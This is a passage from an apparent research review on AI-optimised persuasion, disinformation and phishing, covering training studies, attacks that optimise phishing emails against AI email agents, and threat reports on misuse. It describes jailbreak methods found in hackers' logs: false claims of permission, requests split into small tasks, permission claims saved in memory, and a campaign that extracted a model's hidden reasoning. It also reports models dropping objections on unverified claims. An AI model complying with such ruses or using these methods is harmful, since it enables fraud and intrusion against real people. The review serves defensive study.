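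False content increased in five of the six rows, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's result on social media. The number of posts with false content went from about 17 to about 49 out of 1,024, which is hard to attribute to chance. Qwen's sales pitches with false content went from about 9 to about 13, which could easily be noise. Llama's social media posts became both more accurate and more popular, so approval and falsehood don't always rise together.

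The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of by short biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language still increased. Disinformation in campaign messages didn't increase on average, and the average rise in disinformation on social media was 9% instead of 71%.

More intensive training produced a larger effect. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to play the prosecutor in historical London trials, with a fixed list of evidence for each case. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was how far the prosecutor moved a simulated juror towards conviction. Against a stubborn juror, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Honest tactics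 such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, so winning didn't require lying, but the reward didn't depend on whether the tactics were honest. The best compromise the researchers found combined guidance on honest tactics, some training on clean examples and a penalty for dishonest tactics.

Invention was associated with success here, even though telling a model to make things up didn't help it persuade real people. One possible explanation is that a simulated juror has nothing outside the conversation to check a claim against. El and Zou similarly note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication. There is some reason to doubt that they would, since in the 2026 conversations the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt lied to. Real readers don't seem to punish falsehood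 much, even if they may not reward it, so little would steer an optimiser away from it unless accuracy is part of the score.

A prompt search that used the same kind of score would create the same incentive. It is unclear how far a prompt alone can push a model towards falsehood, and the effect may be weaker than that of training. But prompt optimisation avoids one existing control, the safety checks on training jobs. OpenAI's checks rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o mini on election messages through the company's own service. A prompt optimiser sends only ordinary requests, so a check on training jobs would not detect it.

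### How well simulated readers predict real ones

All of this depends on whether simulated readers react as people do. If they don't, messages optimised to score better with simulated readers may work no better on real people.

The most direct test uses experiments by Upworthy, a news site that showed readers different headlines for the same article and recorded the clicks. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) gave models 2,892 pairs of these headlines and asked which headline in each pair got more clicks.

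| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Asking Qwen3 8B | 53.7% |
| Simple word-based classifier trained on click data | 69.4% |
| Asking Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3 8B trained on click data | 86.5% |

Every pair of headlines had a clear winner, so choosing between two similar drafts would be harder. Qwen also consistently favoured headlines phrased as questions, although these got fewer clicks. An optimiser that used Qwen as its judge would therefore write more and more questions, which would raise its score but reduce actual clicks.

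Other evidence is more favourable to simulation. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4's predictions of the results of 70 survey experiments correlated with the measured effects at about 0.85 to 0.94. The two findings are compatible because surveys record what people say, and people will click on a headline they claim to dislike. It is also easier to tell large effects from small ones across experiments than to pick the better of two headlines about the same story.

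In El and Zou's check with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the share the simulated audience had predicted. The check covered only one model and one task, and shopping is probably easier to simulate than politics.

Adding more simulated readers may not help. Jung and An cite a study in which a panel of ten simulated personas ranked Upworthy headlines worse than a single generic reader did. A panel of real people is useful partly because its members make different mistakes. Personas played by the same model are likely to share many of theirs, so even 18 of them can agree on a wrong answer.

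Simulated readers therefore seem good enough to weed out weak drafts but unreliable for the fine choices that later rounds of a search depend on. An operator could train the simulated readers on real reactions to make them better judges, but this has limits. In Jung and An's other tests, such training greatly improved predictions of likes on short videos. For news clicks, the trained model only matched an untrained one that knew each reader's history, and its predictions of how long people watched videos were far from reliable. A click also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Collecting fresh reactions means posting many versions of a message in public, where the platform can see them.

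### Detection on the receiving side

A platform can look for deceptive messages by checking their claims, their style, their origin or the accounts that post them.

Automated fact-checkers compare a claim with evidence and label it true or false. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they still label claims correctly after a language model rewords the claims persuasively. On one set of claims, with the correct evidence supplied, accuracy fell from 94% to 76% when the rewording was random. It fell to 16% when the attacker could try 15 rewordings of each claim and keep the most damaging one.

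Random rewording rarely got a false claim accepted. With evidence supplied, the fact-checker accepted reworded versions of 7% of the false claims it had originally caught, and rejected reworded versions of 39% of the true claims it had originally accepted. An influence operation could benefit from those rejections, because people soon stop trusting a fact-checker that rejects true statements. In the worst case, though, 76% of the false claims were accepted.

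The worst case is probably too pessimistic. The researchers kept a rewording method if more than 80% of a sample still deserved the original verdict, so some rewordings could change the correct verdict, and an attacker who picks the most damaging version will tend to pick those. The fact-checkers were also small models working on claims from Wikipedia. Even so, chosen rewordings do much more damage than random ones, though the attacker needs to see the fact-checker's scores to choose them. A platform can make that harder by keeping the scores private and limiting how often outsiders can query the system.

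A classifier can instead look at style. The one that Jose and colleagues used to measure propaganda scored 0.98 out of 1 on its own test articles by F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. However, it was trained on news articles and may do worse on short posts. It also flagged 14% of the articles Llama wrote, and 25% of those Mistral wrote, when the models were asked for something other than propaganda. Some of those flags may be correct, since human experts mostly agreed with the classifier on Llama's articles.

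The larger problem is that propaganda style doesn't reveal who wrote a message or why, since a legitimate campaign can use the same emotional language as a covert one. Knowing that a machine wrote the text would not reveal its purpose either, because AI writes a growing share of social media posts and many are presumably harmless. Jose and colleagues also successfully used their classifier's labels to train Llama 3.1 to write less propaganda. Like trained refusals, this training protects a model only while its provider controls the weights.

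Provenance labels, which show where a message came from (for example, that AI wrote it), seem to do little to weaken its effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found something similar with advertising. When a chatbot actively promoted sponsored products, 61% of participants chose one, compared with about 22% of those who used a search page that gave those products better placement. More than half still chose a sponsored product after a warning that the chatbot would promote some products. Labels can still be worthwhile because people are entitled to know what they are reading, but an influence operation is unlikely to label its own posts.

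An operation that wants to fake popular support still needs many accounts to work together, however well an optimiser words each post. Better wording does not hide the accounts' shared timing or shared targets. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia recommend prioritising detecting coordination over removing individual posts, and patterns of behaviour over patterns of language.

The advice on language fits Kronfeld and colleagues' results. Their simulated readers, built from public posts, scored 86% on a test of telling one pro-Russian account's writing from another's. The researchers warn that others could use the same approach to imitate an account. Fake accounts therefore no longer need to sound alike.

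*Beyond Spam Bots* argues for watching how accounts behave, but gives no recall or false-positive rate for this approach. The false-positive rate matters because real supporters of a cause also post the same message on the same day, and a careless detector would silence them along with the fakes. The paper also predicts that AI-run accounts will vary their behaviour to look human.

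## Optimising phishing against people and AI agents

Phishing is fraud in which the sender of a message poses as someone trustworthy to get the reader to click a link, log in to a fake site or hand over a secret. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to a particular person or organisation. Phishing gives an optimiser a clearer score than propaganda does, because a sender can record clicks but can rarely tell whether a post changed anyone's mind.

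The main experiments with people compared fixed sets of messages without running an optimiser, but they still show how much the writing and personal details can change the result. Researchers have run the full optimisation loop against AI agents that handle email, where each trial costs little and deceives no person.

### The effect of personal details

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 working adults in the US about their jobs. GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for each person, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants rated how convincing each email was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

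| Details available to the model | Average rating (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Across 1,436 ratings, the odds of choosing to open the link (the chance of choosing to open it divided by the chance of not doing so) rose by 28% per level. The share of ratings in favour of opening it rose by 11 percentage points from the first level to the fourth, and only the fourth was clearly above the first.

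More personal detail did not always help. A third of the comments about personal details cited them as a reason for suspicion, usually because the details were wrong or vague. Among people who would not have opened the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the first level to 28% at the fourth, and more chose to delete it. This matters to employers because their security teams often depend on reports to warn everyone else.

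The participants knew that every email was a simulated phishing message, and many still said they would open the link. They were presumably imagining how they would react if they didn't know. The survey is therefore better evidence about which emails seem convincing than about how many people would click.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) measured real clicks by 7,741 employees of a German university during its regular security training. For employees with information online, a program searched the web for their email address, and small open models summarised the results and wrote a tailored email. A security researcher wrote another 100 tailored emails by hand. Most other employees received one of two generic emails, one written by GPT-4o and the other by a person.

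| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper gives the first rate as 10.0% because it divides by emails sent instead of emails delivered.

Czybik and colleagues probably overstate the effect of AI personalisation when they conclude that it almost tripled the click rate. Most of their generic emails went to people with no information online, who may use email differently. They also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information. Click rates in this sample ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% across six small groups and averaged about 6%. The rate for personalised emails was somewhat less than double that average. Even this comparison does not isolate the effect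 of the personal details, because the generic emails also covered different topics from the tailored ones.

People with the most public information clicked on about 6% of the AI-written tailored emails, compared with about 12% for everyone else. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models lost specific details when they had more to summarise. But the differences they measured in the emails were small, and people with large public profiles may be warier.

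### AI and human writers

The human-written tailored emails did more than twice as well as the AI-written ones, although their author spent only seven minutes on each. With one author and 99 recipients, the true rate could be between about 17% and 34%, but even the low end is well above the AI's result. The AI models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and a stronger model might narrow the gap.

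Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, found that phishing emails by AI models from 2024 worked about as well as those by human experts. They sent one email to each of 101 volunteers, recruited mostly around universities. In the control group, which received an adapted spam email, 12% clicked. The rates were 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote alone, and 56% for AI emails that people could correct before sending.

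That tie is weaker evidence than it looks. The AI emails contained more personal detail than the experts' emails, and might have done worse without it. Each group also had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the AI emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. The volunteers had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails", while the German university had warned its staff to expect phishing, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies' click rates.

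AI had done worse in an earlier experiment led by Heiding, which Czybik and colleagues summarise. Up to 44% of participants clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with up to 79% for emails that people wrote using psychological techniques. AI seems to have caught up somewhat since then, but the emails and participants changed as well as the models.

In Heiding and Lermen's *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), 12 of 108 older volunteers clicked on at least one AI-written phishing email. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that these emails can work on older people but not that AI made them more effective.

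*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied the trust-building stage of romance scams, in which a fake friend or partner spends weeks winning someone's confidence before asking for money. For a week, 22 participants chatted with two partners they believed were human, one of whom was an AI agent. Participants trusted the agent more and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% for the human operators. The study was small and stopped before the stage at which a scammer asks for money. Popular content filters flagged none of the romance-scam conversations the researchers tested, probably because friendly conversation looks harmless out of context.

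### Searching for messages that get clicks

For a criminal, AI's main advantage may be that it saves time and money. Czybik and colleagues' program took about 45 seconds to write each email, at a cost of about 3 cents. Their human author took almost 12 hours to write 100 emails, which got 24 clicks. In that time, the program could have written about 930 emails on one graphics card and got more than 90 clicks, at the click rate they measured for its emails.

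Heiding and colleagues' phishing tool records who clicked and could use the results to revise its prompts for the next batch of messages, although people wrote the prompts in the experiment. Heiding and Lermen warn that attackers could test many versions of a message on small groups before sending the best one widely.

Small groups would only reveal large differences, though. By a standard statistical calculation, a sender would need about 280 recipients per version to reliably distinguish a click rate of 4% from one of 10%, and about 3,800 to distinguish 10% from 12%. An optimiser that tests dozens of similar versions would therefore have to send many real emails, and any recipient might report one. A group that already sends bulk mail could do this more easily than one that targets a single company.

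An attacker could test messages on simulated readers instead of real recipients, but a message that works on simulated readers may not work on people. This problem mostly disappears when the recipient is a language model, because the attacker can test messages privately on the same commercial model and see exactly how it responds.

### AI agents that handle email

An email agent is a language model that can act on a user's inbox, for example by archiving messages, drafting replies or opening links. It can fail to recognise a phishing email, and it can do what the email asks. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) measured both failures while an optimiser searched for emails that caused them.

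The optimiser, Claude Opus 4.8, revised the instructions for a second model, which wrote the emails. A judge rejected any revision whose emails were unrealistic or contained things like fake system commands, so the attack had to rely on deception. The target agent then handled a fresh batch of phishing and harmless emails. The loop kept the revision if the agent did worse than before. Each search ran for 25 rounds.

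The loop tried to raise a susceptibility score, where a higher number means a more vulnerable agent:

susceptibility = 0.5 × (1 − D) + 0.3 × C + 0.2 × (1 − F1)

D is the share of phishing emails that the agent detected, and C is the share for which it complied with the malicious request. F1 is the measure used for the propaganda classifier in the previous section, so the last term also penalises an agent for treating harmless emails as phishing. Half of the score depends on missed phishing and less than a third on compliance, which is the more dangerous failure.

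Before the searches, the researchers tested all six agents on emails from older public collections. The agents detected every phishing email and complied with none. This was an easy test, because most of those collections date from the 2000s and the models may have seen the emails in training. The table shows the results for new emails, before and after optimisation against each agent.

| Agent | Score before | Score after | Detected before | Detected after | Complied before | Complied after |
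|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.120 | 0.950 | 92% | 0% | 8% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.200 | 0.742 | 75% | 17% | 8% | 58% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.145 | 0.647 | 83% | 17% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.022 | 0.413 | 100% | 45% | 0% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.058 | 0.067 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.050 | 0.058 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen went from missing one phishing email in 12 to missing all 12, and complied with ten of them. Its final score is a slight overestimate because the researchers counted F1 as zero when an agent flagged nothing, although F1 is undefined in that case. Dropping F1 from the score hardly changes the result. GPT-5.4 missed more than half of the optimised emails but rarely complied, so its score of 0.413 mostly reflects poor detection.

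The results after optimisation are the best of many rounds, each tested on about a dozen phishing emails, so luck probably improved them a little, but it could hardly explain the changes for Qwen or Kimi.

Gemini is less secure than its row suggests. When Tan and colleagues gave it emails optimised against Qwen, it detected only 7 of 11 and complied with 2. The search against Gemini had missed a weakness that the search against Qwen found by accident. Claude Sonnet 5 detected every phishing email from all six searches, which is stronger evidence of resistance, though the batches were small.

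The researchers also used patterns from the six searches to write one general set of instructions, then tested the resulting emails on nine agents they had not used in the optimisation. Four of them (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen-Turbo and Qwen-Max) detected fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%. Each percentage is based on the same 11 phishing emails, so an agent that detected none of them could have a true detection rate of up to about 24%. But the same four agents did worst on emails from the six original searches too, so their poor results are unlikely to be due to chance.

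The other five agents detected at least 10 of the 11 phishing emails, but the study defines detection loosely. It counts an email as detected if the agent reports, archives or ignores it, or unsubscribes from the sender. Claude Opus 4.8 took one of these actions on all 20 emails, including the nine harmless ones. Archiving a routine notice is often sensible, so reports are a better measure of false alarms. GPT-5.6 reported all 11 phishing emails but also 5 of the 9 harmless ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reported all 11 and only 1 harmless one.

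These results do not show how often a real attack would succeed. The agents handled one email at a time, the companies were fictional, and any secrets were fake. The researchers scored the actions an agent chose and the replies it drafted, but nothing left the system. In a real company, a spam filter might block the email, the agent might have no access to the secret, or a person might check the reply. A real attacker would also not know exactly how the company had configured its agent.

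On the other hand, a real attacker could send several messages and build on earlier replies, which the experiment did not allow. The general instructions also worked on agents that were not used in the search, so an attacker might not need to copy the victim's system. The results seem strong enough to rule out old phishing collections as a safety test for agents, but not to estimate losses.

### Defences for email agents

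An agent's system prompt can greatly change how much phishing the agent catches. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested 11 models with 10 system prompts on 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 harmless ones. GPT-4o mini let through less than 1% of phishing emails with one prompt and 97% with another. The table shows averages across all 11 models for four of the prompts.

| Priority in the system prompt | Phishing let through | Harmless emails blocked |
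|---|---|---|
| Security | 7% | 57% |
| Balance | 30% | 30% |
| None (minimal instructions) | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency | 55% | 26% |

Telling an agent to be careful mostly made it block more emails, both harmless and phishing. Litvak got better results by telling it to check whether the sender's address and the link used the same domain (the part of an address that identifies a site, such as example.org). With this rule, GPT-4o mini caught 93.7% of the phishing emails but still blocked 3.8% of the harmless ones.

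The rule fails when an attacker controls a domain and uses it for both the address and the link. On Litvak's 73 emails of this kind, the models' average recall was 43.1%, compared with 84.6% on other phishing. With minimal instructions, the same models caught 81.2% of the 73. The rule had apparently led them to ignore other warning signs.

The rule also blocks a lot of ordinary email, such as a colleague's link to a shared document on another company's site. Almost all the harmless emails in the main test had matching domains, which made the rule look better than it was. On 100 harmless emails without matching domains, GPT-4o mini blocked 72%. A company that tunes an agent's prompt on a fixed set of emails can therefore score well on them and still have a weak defence.

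Litvak tried to repair the rule by telling agents that they could block a suspicious email even when the domains matched. GPT-4o mini then caught 76.7% of the 73 difficult emails and blocked 8.2% of harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 98.6% but blocked more than half of the harmless ones, so a prompt that suits one model can make another unusable. In a repeat test of the ten hardest emails, seven to nine still got through on each of three models.

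A model cannot tell from an email's text alone who registered a domain or when. Litvak recommends giving agents outside information, such as a domain's age and lists of known threats. This seems sensible, but Litvak did not test it.

Better detection will still miss some phishing emails, so it would help to require confirmation before an agent sends a secret. The program around the agent should enforce this, because an email that misleads the model still cannot change the program's rules. The program would hold any reply that contains a password or access token until the user approves it, and show the user the recipient and the email containing the request. It should also limit the agent's access to secrets so that a deceptive email can expose fewer of them.

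Neither Litvak nor Tan and colleagues tested a confirmation step. It should help most with agents like Qwen3.7-Plus, which complied with most requests once the emails were good enough. Users may start approving confirmation prompts without reading them if they see too many, so a program should probably ask for confirmation only for secrets, payments and other actions that are hard to undo.

### Defences for people

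Spam filters struggle with well-written phishing because it can look just like ordinary email. When Czybik and colleagues ran their emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged 1 out of 3,949. They had arranged for the emails to bypass the filter during the experiment itself, but this result suggests it would have let nearly all of them through anyway.

Language models may be better at detecting phishing. In Heiding and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and flagged none of 18 harmless ones. With only 18 harmless emails, though, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 15%. The phishing emails were also not optimised to evade the model. Heiding and Lermen point out that attackers can use the same models to revise an email until it passes.

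Removing personal information from the web is another option, but a limited one. The German university had public information linked to about half of its staff, and a university can't easily hide the names and roles of its academics. Attackers may also need little information. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) found that AI could write a personal message from a small number of public Instagram posts. Readers found these messages less suspicious than real phishing emails, but the study did not measure whether anyone would click.

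The evidence for staff training is mixed. Litvak cites a trial by Rozema and Davis with 12,511 employees, in which neither lectures nor interactive training significantly reduced clicks. At the German university, 4.1% of staff clicked on the human-written generic email, compared with 5.3% and 7.0% in two similar exercises in 2024. Czybik and colleagues say the lower rate may reflect greater awareness, but holidays and inactive accounts could also explain it. They recommend including personalised examples in training, which seems worthwhile because tailored emails still got many clicks from staff who had just received training materials.

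Even successful training would leave a large organisation exposed. Suppose an attacker emails 50 people and each has an independent 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is 99.5%, and it is still 92% if training halves each person's chance to 5%. Training may be more useful for encouraging people to report phishing quickly, since one early report can protect the other 49.

Phishing-resistant login makes a click on a phishing link less damaging. With a passkey or a physical security key, the user's device proves its identity with a secret cryptographic key that works only on the genuine site's domain. Even a perfect copy of the login page receives nothing the attacker can reuse. Text-message codes are weaker because a user can type one into a fake site and the attacker can immediately enter it on the real one.

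Czybik and colleagues recommend requiring a second login step for all important services, but their experiment ended at the click, so it doesn't show how many account thefts this would prevent. Phishing-resistant login also can't stop someone from replying with confidential information or sending money. Limiting those losses requires other controls, such as restricting what each account can access and checking unusual payments. One of the people who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's study, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently come close to losing money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

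## What criminals and influence operators have been caught doing

Investigations published in 2026 contain few signs of the automated prompt searches that researchers run in laboratories. Most of the criminals and propagandists seem to have written their own prompts, and simple ones were often enough. The clearest case of a large-scale prompt search involved an organisation trying to copy an AI model rather than run a scam or an influence operation.

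### What the recovered logs contain

In August 2026, Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt logs from hackers' computers. AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor keep these logs of what the user asked for. Investigators usually see only what an attacker made with AI, but they can also see from the logs how the attacker got the model to help.

The methods were basic. Users claimed to own the system they were attacking, or said the work was authorised testing or a security competition, and models often accepted this without proof. Some users split a harmful project into small tasks across several sessions. A fraudster, probably a Russian speaker, saved a claim of permission in the tool's memory so that it applied to every later session, then built a chatbot to cheat people out of cryptocurrency. When a model refused to look for weaknesses in an app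 on the messaging service Telegram, the user switched to an uncensored model, which complied.

Talos concludes that safeguards "did not provide much protection", but its own cases are more mixed. One would-be bug hunter repeatedly got requests for proof of authorisation from the models. A request for help with a fake form for stealing passwords got a refusal, and a request for a tool to flood websites with traffic got a working version followed by an objection. The logs show that a simple claim of permission can work. Talos doesn't say how many users it studied or what share of their harmful requests succeeded, so there is no success rate to compare with the laboratory figures.

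### The two cases nearest to optimisation

Hephaestus is a toolkit for breaking into computer networks. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents and wrote the agents' instructions in neutral language, so that no single request looked like an attack. Talos found little or no sign of refusals. The operators broke into several systems, mainly in Southeast Asia.

The operators systematically reworded their requests, with the same aim as a jailbreak search. But Talos doesn't describe a program that tried different wordings and kept the ones that drew the fewest refusals. The operators seem to have chosen a style that worked and used it throughout. How much the wording mattered is unclear, because dividing up the work also hid its purpose.

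The other case was a bulk-mail operation with a database built for tens of millions of records. The operator sent real messages to old addresses to find out which were still active. A program assigned five subject lines in a fixed rotation and recorded which one each person received. Every email contained an invisible image that sent a signal when the recipient opened the message, and a dashboard compared the results for each subject line.

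That is most of an optimisation loop, with several versions, real readers and a score for each version, but the step that uses the scores seems to be missing. The rotation was fixed, so each subject line went to a fifth of the recipients, however many people opened it. The operator could have dropped the weaker lines by hand, but Talos doesn't report that, or that any program used the results to write the next message.

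By the calculation in the previous section, a close comparison of five subject lines would take about 19,000 recipients, a tiny part of a list this size. The measurements were a bigger problem. The system's email authentication failed throughout the recorded period, Gmail began limiting its messages, and the operator noticed that the delivery statistics were often implausible. An optimiser using those figures could have favoured the wrong subject lines.

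The model that built the system had at first called the mailing "phishing-adjacent". It dropped the objection when the operator claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were former users of the service. It later drafted a four-message campaign that used a political rivalry to promote a mobile game, but the logs contain no confirmation that anyone sent it.

### Influence operations and their reach

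OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish reports on misuse of their own services. In these reports, influence operators use AI to write, translate, edit and code, much as ordinary office workers do. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) concluded that none of the attempts the group had seen to use AI in this way had created "breakthrough capabilities" for influence campaigns.

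OpenAI and Anthropic rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (one community on one platform) to 6. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence cases and rates eight of them. One received a 1, three a 2, three a 3 and one a 4. The table includes four of these cases and one each from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

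| Operation | Reported by | Main use of AI | Reach (rating) | How the company found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio campaign in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Scripts, posts and staff management | Daily FM broadcasts (4) | Tip from outside researchers |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Anthropic | Writing and rewriting articles | Little engagement (2) | Existing investigation in the region |
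| Fake news for rural voters in Bangladesh | Anthropic | Headlines, stories and image prompts | Similar videos on several platforms, no sign of a wider audience (3) | Internal investigation |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Anthropic | Batches of 50 posts | None beyond its own network (1) | Tip from OpenAI |
| Pro-Russian commentary about Africa | OpenAI | Articles and posts | Articles on African news sites (4) | Tip from Meta |
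| Fake think tank promoted from Russia | OpenAI | Promotional posts | Few views per post, but Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers (3) | Investigation of AI-written posts |

The two operations rated 4 reached people through a radio station and established news sites. The scale measures where content spread, so a high rating doesn't mean the messages persuaded anyone.

One of OpenAI's cases suggests that a post's reach depends more on the account than on the wording. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, generated seven posts with a single prompt, and six appeared on X under different accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. This wasn't a controlled experiment, because the posts were worded differently, but wording would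 have to matter far more than it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments to explain a gap that large.

Several operations automated their writing but not the work of improving it. The Bangladeshi operator's program requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts each time, and produced at least 1,500 headlines in all. The French agency's system rewrote the same news stories with opposite political slants for different audiences. It published at least 8,913 articles, and on one day its sites posted near-identical stories within three minutes of each other, which Anthropic took as a sign of coordination.

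A commercial platform aimed at Malaysian elections tracked likes and views on its dashboards, but these counts included engagement from the platform's own network of about a thousand fake accounts. Using them to optimise prompts would mostly select for content that those accounts had been instructed to like.

The closest these influence cases come to message optimisation is a plan in a work report from a Chinese operation that criticised American data centres. The operators planned to use Facebook advertising and "iterative testing of topics, formats and audiences", according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). Ordinary advertisers also do this kind of testing, which can range from a person comparing two adverts to a fully automated loop. OpenAI gives no results from the testing and found little genuine engagement with the campaign.

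### Scams and their losses

Scammers also used AI mostly for routine work. OpenAI banned a network, probably based in Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist answered the men first, and human workers, helped by ChatGPT, later pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks". The scammers' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

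A second network, also probably in Cambodia, posed as law firms that could recover money for people who had already lost it to fraud. It used ChatGPT most often for translation. OpenAI thinks individual victims may have lost thousands of dollars, but again its evidence comes mainly from what the scammers typed.

The largest scam by number of conversations was a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a Chinese studio. In two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found over 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people, who had been told that everyone on the apps was human. The studio used human workers for things the AI couldn't do, such as live video calls. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much money users lost.

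The studio didn't need an elaborate jailbreak. Its system prompt looked like one for an ordinary role-playing app, and the model stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. Gressel and colleagues' romance-scam study found a similar problem with content filters. The studio also tracked which users had begun to suspect that they were talking to a bot. This data could be used to score the prompt and improve it, but Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone did so.

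### Where feedback loops did appear

The providers' reports do contain loops in which the result of one attempt shaped the next. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuild it and check again until it went undetected. The loop has the same structure as prompt optimisation, but it changed software instead of a prompt.

The same group used AI to send phishing emails and watch for successful break-ins. It therefore had the parts of an automated phishing optimiser, but Anthropic's account suggests that a person usually edited the instructions behind these workflows when they needed improving.

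In a different operation, an operator working in Chinese tried to recruit informants among people close to Uyghur fighters in Syria. The operator had Claude play an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the dialect and military terms in deceptive messages and judged whether they suited the target's psychology. Claude's role resembled that of the simulated readers in Kronfeld and colleagues' study, but Anthropic describes quality checks rather than a repeated search for a higher score.

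Google saw the hacking group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test code that exploits them. This was large-scale automation, but the group was looking for working attacks on software, not better wording.

The clearest prompt search in these reports had a different purpose, which was to extract the reasoning Claude produces before it answers. Some AI developers train their own models on the answers of a stronger one. This is called distillation, and Anthropic forbids it without permission. These developers particularly want the stronger model's reasoning, which Anthropic tries to keep from them. One of them sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract it. Most failed, but the developer used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

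This is prompt search at a larger scale than the GEPA and SIMBA runs described earlier, but it may not have been a full optimisation loop. Anthropic describes one round of tests followed by exploitation, and doesn't say whether a program wrote the variations or used early results to design later ones.

### Why so little automated search has turned up

Part of the answer may be that investigators can't see automated prompt optimisation. Talos obtained its logs because hackers had exposed them online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. Hackers who make that mistake may also be less likely to build an optimiser, although some of those in the logs were highly skilled.

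AI companies have a different blind spot, because they see only what users send to their own services. Someone could run an automated prompt search on an open model at home and use only the finished prompt on a commercial one, where it might look human-written. The companies may also withhold the details of a search to avoid teaching others how to do it.

On the other hand, providers can see searches that people run directly against their models. Anthropic says it chose the cases in its report for being notable and novel, not typical. An automated search for better scam messages would probably have qualified, so its absence is some evidence that such searches are rare on Claude, or at least that Anthropic hasn't caught any.

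The investigators also have commercial interests. Cisco sells protection for AI systems, and a researcher at its Talos unit told Axios that companies should build their own safeguards instead of trusting those in the models. AI companies benefit from showing that they catch abusers and from reporting that the abuse had little effect. These incentives could affect which cases the investigators publish and how they describe the harm, but they give no obvious reason to hide evidence of automated search, which a security company might well want to publicise.

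If automated search really is rare, that may be because it's hard to do without a reliable score, enough attempts and an account that isn't banned along the way. This seems the better explanation for the lack of optimised propaganda and scam messages. Few of these operators had a good measure of persuasion, and several had no large audience to test messages on. Skilled groups built optimisation loops when the score was clear, as with malware that a security product either detects or doesn't.

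For jailbreaks, the more likely reason is that simple requests still work. An attacker has little reason to try thousands of prompts when a false claim of permission can overcome a refusal. Even a firm refusal may only send the attacker elsewhere. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. Weeks later, the user asked it to edit a report indicating that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

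This could change if models become harder to talk out of refusing. According to Anthropic, some of the developers copying Claude began with relatively simple instructions and developed more techniques as its defences improved. They couldn't switch to another model, because they wanted to copy Claude. An attacker who wants to deceive a particular company's email agent can't switch either. I expect automated search would spread first among attackers like these, who have to get past one particular model's defences.

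## Filters that judge one request at a time

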